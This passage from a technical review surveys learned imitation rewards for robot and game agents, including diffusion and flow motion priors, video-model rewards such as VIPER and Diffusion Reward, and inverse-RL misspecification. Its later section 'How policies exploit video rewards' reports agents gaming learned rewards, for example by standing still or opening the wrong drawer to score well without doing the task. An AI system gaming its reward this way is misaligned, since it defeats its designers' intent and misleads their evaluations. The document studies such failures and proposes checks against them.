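AMP had the lower pose error on four of the six motions, and NEAR's smoothness was closer to the expert's on four. NEAR did worst relative to AMP when it had only one clip. Diwan and colleagues say this is because NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution, while a discriminator only has to classify. There may be another cause in the mummy walk, where NEAR's imitators averaged 0.33 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across five runs, while the expert walked at 0.73 m/s. In some runs the imitator probably barely walked, which is a known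 risk of rewarding likelihood alone. All these figures come from only the 20 highest-scoring episodes of each run.

The evidence for switching noise levels is weak. Compared with a fixed level, switching cut the pose error on the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94, but it made almost no difference to walking or running. When the agent also received a task reward, switching made the crane pose slightly worse. The agent's reward also often dropped abruptly at a switch, which undermines the claim that NEAR's reward is stationary.

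Combining NEAR with a task reward worked better. When the humanoid had to run to a target, NEAR earned an average task return of 1.74 and AMP earned −0.15. NEAR also did better when the humanoid had to walk to the target, with 2.75 against AMP's 2.23, but AMP did slightly better when the humanoid had to walk to the target and punch it.

Later motion priors also use a task reward to determine what the agent does and a frozen model of human motion to determine how it does it. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) gives the formula for Score-Matching Motion Priors, a method from 2025. The method adds noise to the agent's motion at three levels, uses a diffusion model to predict that noise, and gives a reward that shrinks exponentially as the prediction error grows. *FMP* (2026) uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and compares the agent's motion with an explicit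 reference motion, which engineers can inspect or restrict to parts of the body.

A diffusion model's prediction error, with suitable weights on the noise levels, is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. The reward in Score-Matching Motion Priors is therefore close to a likelihood reward, and easily predicted motions such as standing still should score well. The policy then needs the task reward as an incentive to move.

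### SMILING: subtracting the imitator's own error

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, in effect add the missing self-model. Their method, SMILING, compares the scores of the imitator's and the expert's state distributions after adding noise to both. The *diffusion score divergence* is

D(p_I, p_D) = E_I ‖ ∇log p_I,t(sₜ) − ∇log p_D,t(sₜ) ‖²

Here t is the noise level, sₜ is a noisy version of one of the imitator's states, and the average is over states, noise levels and noise. SMILING compares distributions of single states, so it matches state occupancy.

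The obvious approach, training a score network for each agent and taking the squared difference of their outputs, can produce an arbitrarily large error, as Wu and colleagues show. Suppose that at some noisy state the expert's network outputs 3 and the imitator's true score is 1, so the squared difference should be 4. If the imitator's network outputs 1.1, the estimate is 3.61, an error of 0.39. But the expert's network was not trained on such states and could output 30 instead. The same error of 0.1 in the imitator's network would then change the squared difference by 5.79.

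SMILING replaces the imitator's unknown score with n, the score of the added noise, which it can compute exactly. On average, n equals the imitator's true score. But the average of a square also includes the variance. If n is −1 or 3 with equal probability, its average is 1, as it should be, but the average squared distance from the expert's 3 is 8 instead of 4. The excess of 4 is the variance of n, and the imitator's network can estimate it, because it is the smallest error that any prediction of n can achieve. The cost of a state is therefore

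c(s) = E[ ‖g_D(sₜ) − n‖² − ‖g_I(sₜ) − n‖² ]

where g_D and g_I are the two networks. If g_I outputs 1.1, the estimate is 8 − 4.01 = 3.99. The error is 0.01, and it stays 0.01 if the expert's network outputs 30.

This cost has the same structure as the likelihood-ratio reward, with prediction errors in place of log-probabilities. A poor self-model likewise makes the imitator look better than it is. Wu and colleagues present SMILING as an alternative to adversarial training, but they solve it as a zero-sum game between g_I and the policy. They fit g_I to states from all previous policies, much as Lee and colleagues did to stop their density model and policy from cycling.

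### A bound that grows in proportion to the episode

The main theorem limits how much more the imitator's behaviour costs than the expert's under the true, unknown cost. For an episode of H steps, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

√(V × ε) + ε × H

V is the smaller of the expert's and the imitator's variance in total cost. ε combines the errors in fitting the expert's score, fitting the imitator's score and optimising the policy. In the worst case the bound grows in proportion to H, whereas the compounding errors of behavioural cloning can grow faster. If the total cost barely varies and the other errors are negligible, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of expert states. Earlier bounds for comparable methods shrank as 1/√N.

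The theorem requires g_D to be accurate only on the expert's states. A policy with near-zero divergence must resemble the distribution that g_D describes, which is close to the expert's, so a policy cannot succeed by mostly visiting states unlike the expert's. This argument covers the final result but not the training that leads to it. g_D is still unreliable far from the expert's data, and the theorem assumes that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy in every round. The guarantee also applies to an agent that picks one of its successive policies at random for each episode.

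SMILING received five expert episodes per task, compared with FORM's 1,000. It clearly beat every baseline, including an adversarial method called Discriminator Actor-Critic (DAC), on five of six tasks. In the tunnel-crawling task, SMILING's humanoid came close to the expert's score, while DAC's collapsed. SMILING's humanoid also walked through a dense field of poles, though less steadily than the expert. No method matched the expert at sitting down. On a walking task, SMILING approached expert performance with 5,000 expert states, whereas DAC needed 25,000.

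Wu and colleagues suggest that scores are easier to represent than discriminators. If two agents' states are normally distributed, each score is a linear function of the state, but the ideal discriminator is not. They tested this on Cheetah Run by making all the networks linear. SMILING still learned well, while DAC learned much more slowly and its results varied widely.

### Learning from poor behaviour

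Noise is an imperfect substitute for a beginner's mistakes. It shifts each reading independently, so it produces physically impossible transitions, such as a foot sinking into the floor. A beginner's mistakes are always physically possible, and real examples of them are easy to get.

*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) uses the imitator's own practice to learn rewards for behaviour the expert never showed. Its method, DIFO, trains a diffusion model as a discriminator between the expert's transitions and the imitator's. The imitator's data helped the reward extend to states outside the demonstrations, and DIFO beat seven earlier methods across navigation, manipulation, locomotion and image-based games. Like other discriminators, however, it could rely on an irrelevant difference such as wall colour.

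*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, from January 2026, uses old recordings instead. The imitator cannot practise. It has one expert episode without actions and a large set of recordings, with actions, from mostly weaker agents. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from short stretches of these recordings, and half of its network then serves to turn any stretch of states into a vector of length 1. The reward for a state depends on the distances from its vector to the m nearest expert vectors:

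r = −(1/m) Σ ln(1 + distance/σ)

The logarithm comes from a standard density estimate. If a point in n-dimensional space is at distance d from the nearest expert points, the expert density there is roughly proportional to 1/dⁿ, so its logarithm is −n ln d plus a constant. IL-flOw's reward has the same form when the agent chooses the best blur. Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps the reward finite at an expert point. The reward also cannot become very negative, because vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart.

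The hardest tests used recordings that contained no expert behaviour at all. The table compares rewards for the same learning algorithm on recordings from medium-quality agents, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level:

| Robot | Same reward everywhere | Distance between raw states | Distance between learned vectors | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 60.0 | 61.3 | 67.9 | 111.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 42.8 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 88.8 |
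| Walker2d | 76.4 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 106.9 |
| Ant | 92.7 | 114.5 | 124.1 | 130.8 |

The learned vectors beat raw distances every time. But an agent given the same reward for everything reached most of the final score, so much of the performance comes from the learning algorithm, which stays close to the recorded behaviour. The reward brought the imitator near the expert only on Ant. The gap between this method and its rivals was wider when half the recordings came from random behaviour. On HalfCheetah, this method scored 44.2 and the best method that estimates occupancy ratios scored 16.5.

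The method failed on one version of a door-opening task for a simulated hand, scoring 11.2 where a rival method scored 100.9. The paper suggests that the vectors reflect the phase of a task more than whether it succeeds. The vector for a failed attempt to turn the handle may be closest to that of a successful turn, so the failed attempt earns a good reward.

### Checking a reward before training on it

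Jaegle and colleagues found that the expert model's fit to the films poorly predicts the quality of the reward. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports a related effect in normalizing flows for images, where partly trained flows matched or, in most cases, beat fully trained ones at recognising unfamiliar data. The model that fits the films best may therefore be worse at scoring behaviour they don't show.

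A better test is to score recordings of known quality. Chang and colleagues added random noise to their expert's actions, from none to enough to make it perform no better than a random agent. They then plotted the learned reward against the true reward for these episodes, unseen expert episodes and random behaviour. The learned reward rose with the true reward on all three robots. Someone without a true reward could rank the episodes by noise level instead, but would still need an expert that can perform on request, whereas random behaviour by the imitator is easy to record.

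*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) proposes two conditions for an imitation reward. It should be highest at exactly the states in the reference motion, and it should fall steadily as the agent moves away from them. When Diwan and colleagues perturbed the expert's data by increasing amounts, which tests the second condition, the output of AMP's discriminator fell on average but varied widely at any given distance. The first condition is too strict for a likelihood reward if the expert's behaviour varies, because such a reward peaks at the most likely behaviour, which the expert may never have produced.

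Testing the reward on noisy experts and random agents would not have revealed that the Mario agent could earn it by standing still, because neither stands still for long. A test set should therefore include recordings of inactivity and of simple repeated movements. An imitator may still find a rewarded behaviour that nobody thought to record, so some trial training is hard to avoid. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) accordingly evaluates both how well its learned reward generalises and whether agents acquire physical skills from it.

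During training, it is a warning sign if the imitator's average log p_D is higher than that of held-out expert episodes. If the expert who shows heads 60% of the time averages −0.673 per coin and the imitator averages −0.55, the imitator is no longer matching the expert, because it has found behaviour to which the model assigns a higher probability than the expert's own. An equal average is weaker evidence of a match, because an imitator that repeats one fixed pattern can also achieve it.

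## Video models as reward functions

Most of the rewards in the experiments so far were computed from joint readings, which are available in a simulator but not in a video. Even a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Escontrela and colleagues showed in 2023 that likelihood can still work as a reward at this scale. Their method, VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards), learned tasks from pixels without any task reward. Most later methods have kept the video model but replaced likelihood with a different reward.

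### From pixels to codes to a reward

VIPER first trains a compression network, called a VQ-GAN, which lays a grid over each frame and replaces each cell with one of 1,024 codes. Simple scenes get an 8-by-8 grid (64 codes) and more detailed ones a 16-by-16 grid (256 codes). A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the codes of expert videos one at a time. It predicts each code from the recent frames and the codes already filled in for the current frame. The likelihood reward for a new frame is the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes, zᵢ:

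log p_D(xₜ₊₁ | recent frames) ≈ Σᵢ log p_D(zᵢ | earlier codes)

The sign is ≈ because different sets of codes can stand for the same image, and an exact calculation would have to add them all up.

If the transformer gives each of 64 codes a probability of 0.9, the frame's reward is 64 × ln 0.9 ≈ −6.7. At 0.8 the reward is −14.3, and if the transformer gave all 1,024 possible codes equal probability, it would be −444. Because the codes are discrete, no probability exceeds one, so the reward never exceeds zero. VIPER therefore avoids the unbounded log-densities that can arise when a robot's possible states lie on a lower-dimensional surface. However, the reward gives a code that covers a patch of wall the same weight as one that covers the gripper.

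The agent trains on this reward plus an exploration bonus, without a self-model. The video model stays frozen. Scoring frames in batches slowed training only slightly.

### Twenty-eight tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, seven Atari games and six tasks from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. They trained one video model per suite. For the Control Suite and Atari, the expert videos came from agents trained on the true reward. They kept the best 50 of 1,000 episodes for each control task and the best 100 for each game. For RLBench, a motion planner supplied 100 recordings per task.

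On the Control Suite, VIPER performed almost as well as the experts, which had learned from exact states and a detailed task reward. It also approached the experts' scores on Atari. On RLBench, it did better than agents trained on the task's own reward, which arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions. A video model gives feedback at every frame, so an agent can learn better from it than from a true reward that rarely appears.

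VIPER also beat Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a discriminator-based method, in all three suites. AMP did far worse when one discriminator was trained on videos of every task than when it was trained only on the current task. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the shared discriminator learned to classify every frame of the current task as fake, which leaves the agent with no signal for improvement. They stopped the AMP runs on the Control Suite early because of poor results, so AMP's performance there after full training is unknown.

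In further tests on the Control Suite, Escontrela and colleagues varied one component at a time. Performance rose as they increased the weight on the exploration bonus from zero until it equaled the weight on the likelihood. It also rose when they gave the model more past frames, though each extra frame helped less. Replacing the transformer with MaskGIT, which predicts many codes in parallel, hurt performance badly and made the reward about eight times slower to compute. They suggest that parallel prediction gives noisier likelihoods.

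They also tested whether the reward works for a combination of arm and task that no video showed. They trained a video model on 23 tasks performed by a Sawyer robot arm and 30 performed by a Franka arm, with 20 tasks in common. None of the videos showed the Franka arm doing a particular task with a saucepan. The model still gave expert recordings of that combination a higher likelihood than random movements, and an agent trained on the reward learned the task. This is good evidence that a video model can recombine familiar parts, though the test covered only one combination. Because the training videos showed the Franka arm doing 30 other tasks, the result is little evidence that the reward would work for an unfamiliar arm.

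### Standing still, a scoreboard and a lost ball

VIPER's failures mostly follow from what a likelihood reward measures. The most common is standing still, as Mario did. In RLBench, the arms rarely moved until the video model used only every fourth frame, because the recorded arm accelerates slowly and the controller runs fast, so neighbouring frames look almost the same. If the model scores each frame without the earlier ones as context, the agent does best by finding a typical pose and holding it. Agents also often froze when Escontrela and colleagues replaced the transformer with a network that outputs a single prediction instead of a distribution.

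In Pong, the scoreboard disturbed the reward. The experts never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every training video. Once the opponent scored against a learning agent, the screen showed a digit that had never appeared there in the training videos, and the agent began to behave erratically. Some penalty for conceding a point is reasonable, but the digit stays on the screen and also affects the reward for good play afterwards. A self-model would not have solved this, because it would soon learn to assign the digit a high probability while the expert model still assigned it a low one. Masking the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable, but it requires someone to know which part of the image is irrelevant.

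Compression can cause the opposite problem by removing details that matter. If the codes are too coarse, they lose the ball in the Atari game Breakout, and a reward computed from them cannot distinguish a hit from a miss. A finer grid keeps small objects but leaves room for fewer past frames, because the transformer has to process every code. Sixteen frames make 1,024 codes on the coarse grid and 4,096 on the fine one.

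### Diffusion Reward: certainty instead of likelihood

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, made two criticisms of VIPER. Its video model struggled with complicated scenes, and its reward dropped sharply on expert videos outside the training set, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. They changed both the model and the reward. A diffusion model that generates the next frame's codes replaces the transformer. The reward measures how certain this model is about the next frame:

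r = −H(p_D(· | recent frames)) = Σₓ p_D(x | recent frames) log p_D(x | recent frames)

The sum runs over every frame x that the model might predict, so the reward does not depend on which frame the agent produces next. It is the average likelihood reward that the *expert* would earn at the next step. With the expert who shows heads 60% of the time, the agent earns −0.673 for either heads or tails. Maximising this reward is therefore not sequence matching, even if the model is perfect.

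The agent's action affects the reward only by changing the recent frames from which the model makes its next prediction. Huang and colleagues rely on the observation that the model's predictions vary less after expert behaviour than after clumsy behaviour. The visual distance they measured between different continuations of the same episode averaged 0.017 for expert episodes from the training set, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.060 when all of them were.

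This regularity may not hold elsewhere. Like the likelihood reward, the certainty reward favours states where the expert is predictable. The filmed arm stays at rest with probability 0.9. If it can start to move in only one way, and four continuations are equally likely once it is moving, the agent earns about −0.33 per step at rest and −1.39 per step in motion.

In practice the agent's reward has two more parts, a bonus for novel observations and the task's own sparse reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After rescaling the certainty term to the expert's typical range, Huang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.05, against 0.95 for novelty and 1 for success. (They set the novelty weight to zero when a robot hand had to turn a pen, because the bonus could lead the hand to drop it.)

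### Ten manipulation tasks

The tests covered seven simulated gripper tasks from MetaWorld and three simulated hand tasks from Adroit. The models trained on 20 expert videos per gripper task and 50 per hand task. With the same amount of practice, Diffusion Reward outperformed the best competing method by 38% on the gripper tasks and 35% on the hand tasks. It also did better than VIPER on most of eight other MetaWorld tasks that were not in the training videos.

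VIPER did worse than an agent with only the task reward and a novelty bonus, partly because its reward is a sum of log-probabilities over 64 codes, which can easily outweigh the other two rewards. VIPER improved when Huang and colleagues rescaled its reward, but it still trailed. They also tried both types of reward with both types of model on two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. The certainty reward worked better than the likelihood reward with either model, and the diffusion model did better than the transformer with either reward.

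Certainty itself may not explain the gain. Learning stalled partway through when Huang and colleagues estimated certainty by averaging four samples instead of using one, although the final performance was satisfactory. A more accurate estimate should have helped if certainty were the useful signal. Learning also got worse when they removed the random noise from the diffusion sampling. They think the noise helps the agent explore.

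Removing the sparse reward also reduced performance dramatically, though less so on the door task, where reaching a novel state largely coincides with completing the task. VIPER's original experiments used no task reward, so they show that a video model can specify a task, whereas the Diffusion Reward experiments show that it can speed up learning when a separate reward specifies the task.

### Later re-runs

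More recent tests have been harsh on both methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, retrained them on expert videos from 12 MetaWorld tasks and four from ManiSkill, another simulated collection. Every simulated agent also received the benchmark's sparse reward and an exploration bonus. For the real-robot tests, each method scored the same 150 recorded demonstrations, and a policy learned from those scores without practising. The table shows final success rates:

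| Learned reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% | not tested |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

ReWiND estimates how much of the task is complete, and DiTaR is Li and colleagues' own method. In simulation, adding VIPER or Diffusion Reward was worse than adding nothing. Their ranking on MetaWorld was also the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. The real-robot results deserve caution because they come from 30 trials per method. The exact figures also deserve caution because researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but even so, a helpful reward should not become harmful so easily.

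Li and colleagues also changed the lighting and camera angle in expert videos without changing the behaviour. Heavy lighting changes on MetaWorld shifted the average reward by 50% for VIPER and 39% for Diffusion Reward, and turning the camera by 8 degrees shifted it by 41% and 45%. Shuffling neighbouring frames lowered VIPER's reward by 10% and Diffusion Reward's by 0.6%, which fits the formulas, since only VIPER scores the observed next frame.

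DiTaR is the nearest of the newer methods to a likelihood reward. It uses the written task description to separate the changes that matter from other visual changes, then trains a generative model to predict the first kind. The prediction error, eₜ, gives a measure of fit, φₜ = exp(−eₜ), and the agent's reward is the *change* in fit over a short interval:

rₜ = φₜ − φₜ₋Δ

An agent that stands still keeps the fit roughly constant and receives roughly zero reward. Without discounting, the rewards telescope as they do in potential-based shaping, so an episode's total depends only on the fit near its beginning and end. This removes the incentive to linger in predictable states. For the same reason, the reward provides little information about the task, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that DiTaR still depends on the sparse reward. Agents rewarded for the fit itself instead of its change learned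 more slowly on several tasks but did about equally well on one. Separating out the relevant changes seems to matter more, because without that step the success rate on MetaWorld fell from 94.3% to 67.2%.

### Why large video models rarely supply likelihoods

VIPER's video models were small, and each learned from only several hundred expert videos. Escontrela and colleagues expected larger pretrained models to generalise better. Such models now exist, but few researchers have used them as likelihood rewards. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to December 2025, lists only VIPER and Diffusion Reward as representative methods under reward prediction alone.

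One obstacle is the amount of computation needed to calculate likelihoods. VIPER's transformer produces log-probabilities in a single pass, but most large video models use diffusion or flow matching, which don't. *ReWorld* (2026) explains that the computation needed for a flow-based model's exact log-likelihood grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Doubling a video's width and height quadruples its dimensions, so the computation increases sixteenfold. *ReWorld* uses the model's denoising error instead, on the reasoning that a likely video is easy to denoise.

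*ViVa* (2026) instead converts a pretrained video generator into a network that estimates, as a single number, how valuable the current situation is. Two other methods use the generator to show what success would look like, then measure how closely the agent's behaviour resembles it.

### GenReward: comparison with a generated film

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, have a large video model generate a film of the task from a written instruction and a starting image. Their method, GenReward, adds two rewards to the task's own:

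- *Resemblance to the whole film.* The video model's encoder turns 16 frames of the agent's episode and 16 frames of the generated film into vectors. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way.
- *Progress towards a goal frame.* CLIP, a model that matches images to text, picks the generated frame that best fits the instruction. Another network estimates how likely the agent is to reach that frame from its current state and action.

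Wang and colleagues compared GenReward with the task's detailed reward alone, Diffusion Reward and two other rewards based on pretrained models. On five MetaWorld tasks, GenReward gave a higher average return than the detailed reward alone, for example 822 against 398 on picking from a bin and 814 against 154 on placing an object on a shelf. Wang and colleagues were the second group to get poor results from Diffusion Reward. It scored 0% on the hand's door-opening task, where Huang and colleagues had reported a clear lead for it. GenReward scored 90% on that task, and the task reward alone scored 60%.

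It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the generated video. The agent receives the video reward every 128 steps, or twice in a 256-step episode, and the reward's listed weight is 0.01. It can therefore add at most 0.02 to a return in the hundreds, unless the code rescales it. The goal-frame reward is not capped this way and may account for more of the gain. Wang and colleagues also tested faulty videos in which objects jumped from place to place. The return on a pick-and-place task fell from 796 to 574, which was still above the 454 achieved with the task reward alone. The content of the video therefore matters, but a good part of the benefit remains even when the video is physically impossible.

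GenReward gives up likelihood, so it doesn't need a recording of an expert doing the exact task, and on some tasks it worked with a text-to-video model that had no extra training. However, a single video cannot represent a distribution. If the video shows the gripper approaching from the left, an equally good approach from the right looks less like it and scores lower. A likelihood model trained on both approaches would score both highly. The setup also takes a lot of compute. Adapting the video model took seven days on 16 high-end graphics processors, although training the agent took only about 4% longer than with the task reward alone.

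### Dream2Reward: comparison of changes

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, compare movements instead of whole films. Their model learns from successful demonstrations by people and robots. From four recent frames and an instruction, it predicts how the scene should look half a second later, expressed as a vector of image features. Let v be the predicted change in this vector and u the change that actually occurs. The reward starts from two quantities:

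a = cos(u, v) and m = exp(−|ln(‖u‖/‖v‖)|)

The first, a, measures agreement in direction, and the second, m, measures agreement in size. The reward is a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m), clipped to between −1 and 1. A change that matches the prediction earns 1. A change in the right direction but half the predicted size earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and one of the right size in the opposite direction earns −1. If the model predicts movement but nothing moves, the reward is about −0.3, so standing still is penalized even when a still image is easy to predict.

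To test the reward, Zhang and colleagues scored 400 episodes from a real robot and measured how often a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is chance. The figure was 95% for Dream2Reward, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, two general-purpose reward models that judge progress from video. However, 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while every failure came from the robot's own policy, so a reward could score well partly by recognising the human demonstrations.

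Zhang and colleagues then kept the same trained network but used its denoising error as the reward, much as *ReWorld* uses it to approximate likelihood. This scored 46%, slightly worse than chance. The network evidently contained useful information about success that denoising error didn't capture. The test covered only one network and was run by people who favour another reward, and denoising error is only a rough proxy for likelihood. Even so, the result is direct evidence that a strong generative model doesn't automatically give a good likelihood reward.

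Dream2Reward also trained agents from scratch without any task reward on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, and reached nearly full success on both. Robo-Dopamine solved neither. On four real-robot tasks, where policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, Dream2Reward succeeded in 34.5% of trials, compared with 28% for Robometer and 17% for plain imitation. With 200 trials per method, the difference between Dream2Reward and Robometer could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues did not train policies with VIPER or Diffusion Reward, so the experiments don't directly compare Dream2Reward with either.

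Because the method always starts from the same random noise, the model makes only one prediction for each situation. If an expert can pass an obstacle on either side and the model predicts the left, an agent that goes right may get a negative reward for a good move. VIPER's transformer can give both routes a high probability.

### How policies exploit video rewards

The Mario agent that waited at the start of the level and the arms that hardly moved exploited their likelihood rewards, scoring well without doing the task. Rewards that do not use likelihood can be exploited too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model judged from images whether a robot had finished assembling a nut. It often gave credit too early, and the predicted reward rose throughout training even though the agent never completed the task. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion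 Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a robot missed the handle of a microwave, pulled back anyway and still received some positive reward from VIP, an older reward learned from video.

Exploitation is harder to notice when the policy also improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward was the true outcome from the simulator, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6. A physical robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the true outcome.

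The explanation starts from a standard form of training that penalises the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways. If success and opening the wrong drawer each earn a reward of 1 and other failures earn 0, the shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. An error becomes more common if it earns more reward than the outcomes it replaces, even if it never earns more than success.

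The usual accuracy check did not reveal this. Robometer ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, because most failures were obvious. When the failure was moving the wrong drawer, it ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Luo and colleagues used their rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of blocks would lead the robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. The remedy was to score each attempt again on images redrawn with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place. The robot then got no reward for moving the wrong drawer, and the increase in wrong drawers almost disappeared.

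Robometer predicts success rather than likelihood, but the rule depends only on outcomes' relative scores. A video of a robot smoothly opening the wrong drawer shares most of its codes with the expert's videos. VIPER might therefore give it a much higher reward than a video of a robot fumbling at the right drawer, and training would then make the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, notes that robotics researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can optimise a learned judge before its scores stop tracking the task. It proposes scoring the policy's attempts at each stage of training with both the training reward and a panel of other models. A policy that has really improved should score well on both. The panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. In the drawer task, training with a second reward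 model, RoboReward, raised the rate of wrong-drawer errors by 11.6 points, so a panel consisting of RoboReward might well have given high scores to the policy that had gone wrong when trained with Robometer.

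## Experts who err, teach or have a different body

Even a perfect model of the expert's films only describes what the expert did. The person training the imitator usually wants a task done, and gets from one to the other by relying on four premises:

1. The expert was pursuing the task that this person has in mind.
2. Where the expert fell short of the best behaviour, its errors followed a known pattern.
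3. The films contain what matters to the task.
4. The imitator can produce the same observations.

### Habits and slips

The likelihood reward discourages an expert's rare errors and preserves its common ones. Suppose the expert taps 95% of its blocks on the table before stacking them, and the tap serves no purpose. Skipping the tap lowers the likelihood reward by ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, just as it would if the tap were essential. An imitator that maximises the likelihood reward taps every block, while one that maximises the likelihood-ratio reward taps 95% of them. If the expert instead drops 5% of its blocks by accident, dropping a block lowers the likelihood reward by the same 2.94, and an imitator that maximises this reward can become more reliable than the expert.

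Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for a standard model of imperfect experts. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the value of taking the action and then behaving optimally, and β sets how strongly the expert prefers better actions. A learner that assumes this model finds a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the real expert takes the best action most often in every state. An expert who takes the best of three actions 40% of the time and the others 30% each meets this condition, but one who takes the best action 45% of the time and a habitual mistake 55% does not. The theorem also requires every action to have nonzero probability, although *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that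 many learning algorithms should not need this requirement.

A learner that assumes a perfect expert has no such margin, because any departure from optimality can mislead it. The soft-optimal model is also fragile, because a soft-optimal expert values having options later. Suppose action A ends the episode with a reward of 1, while B leads to ten ways of finishing, each worth 0.5. A is better, but at a temperature of 1 this expert chooses B 86% of the time, because having ten options adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to B's value. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude from the same observations that B was better.

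### Small mistakes about the expert

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how large the resulting errors can be. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). They proved that, in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two rewards almost 1 apart can produce almost identical behaviour.

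When an expert is nearly indifferent, an error of half a percentage point in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preference. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 picks the red tray 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the blue one, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. The reversal does little harm if the expert hardly cares about the trays, and the distance measure exaggerates that harm because it ignores the size of a reward. But a clumsy expert with a strong preference could behave in the same way, and the reversal would then matter more.

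A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can produce an error of about 0.5, no matter how small the mistake is, whereas a wrong temperature does not harm the ranking. With the likelihood reward, if the expert discounts at 0.9 and the imitator at 0.91, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the imitator undervalues each next state by 0.01V(s′). If two next states differ in value by 10, this shifts the comparison between them by only 0.1. If they differ by 500 and the better choice is ahead by only 1, the shift is 5, which can reverse the choice. These theorems describe worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that knowing more about what the reward can look like may rule some of them out.

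Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) gave a similar result. The learner's inferences were worse when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, and this drop in quality was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, the learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one.

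### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a learner cannot infer an expert's errors along with its goals without further assumptions. They describe an expert by a reward and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and so contains all the expert's skill and bias. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The tapping expert may enjoy tapping and act rationally, or it may hate tapping and consistently choose what it hates. Filming the expert in more environments may not show which explanation is right, because both can fit the new films too.

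Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The reward and planner together must reproduce the expert's behaviour, so this program cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Some absurd explanations come close to this limit, such as an expert with no preferences and a fixed habit for every situation, or one that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it barely lengthens the program, so a sensible goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

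Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, and people disagree about these details. The likelihood reward is close to one of the absurd explanations because it implies that the expert prefers whatever the expert usually does.

They conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. For example, an engineer supplies one by telling the learner that taps are worthless. People presumably share many such assumptions, since they often agree when they judge one another's errors.

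### Several imperfect experts

Engineers may also know roughly how far each expert falls short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this knowledge instead of a model of how experts err. For each expert k, the engineer states a bound εₖ, and the method keeps every reward r that satisfies

(best possible return under r) − (expert k's return under r) ≤ εₖ

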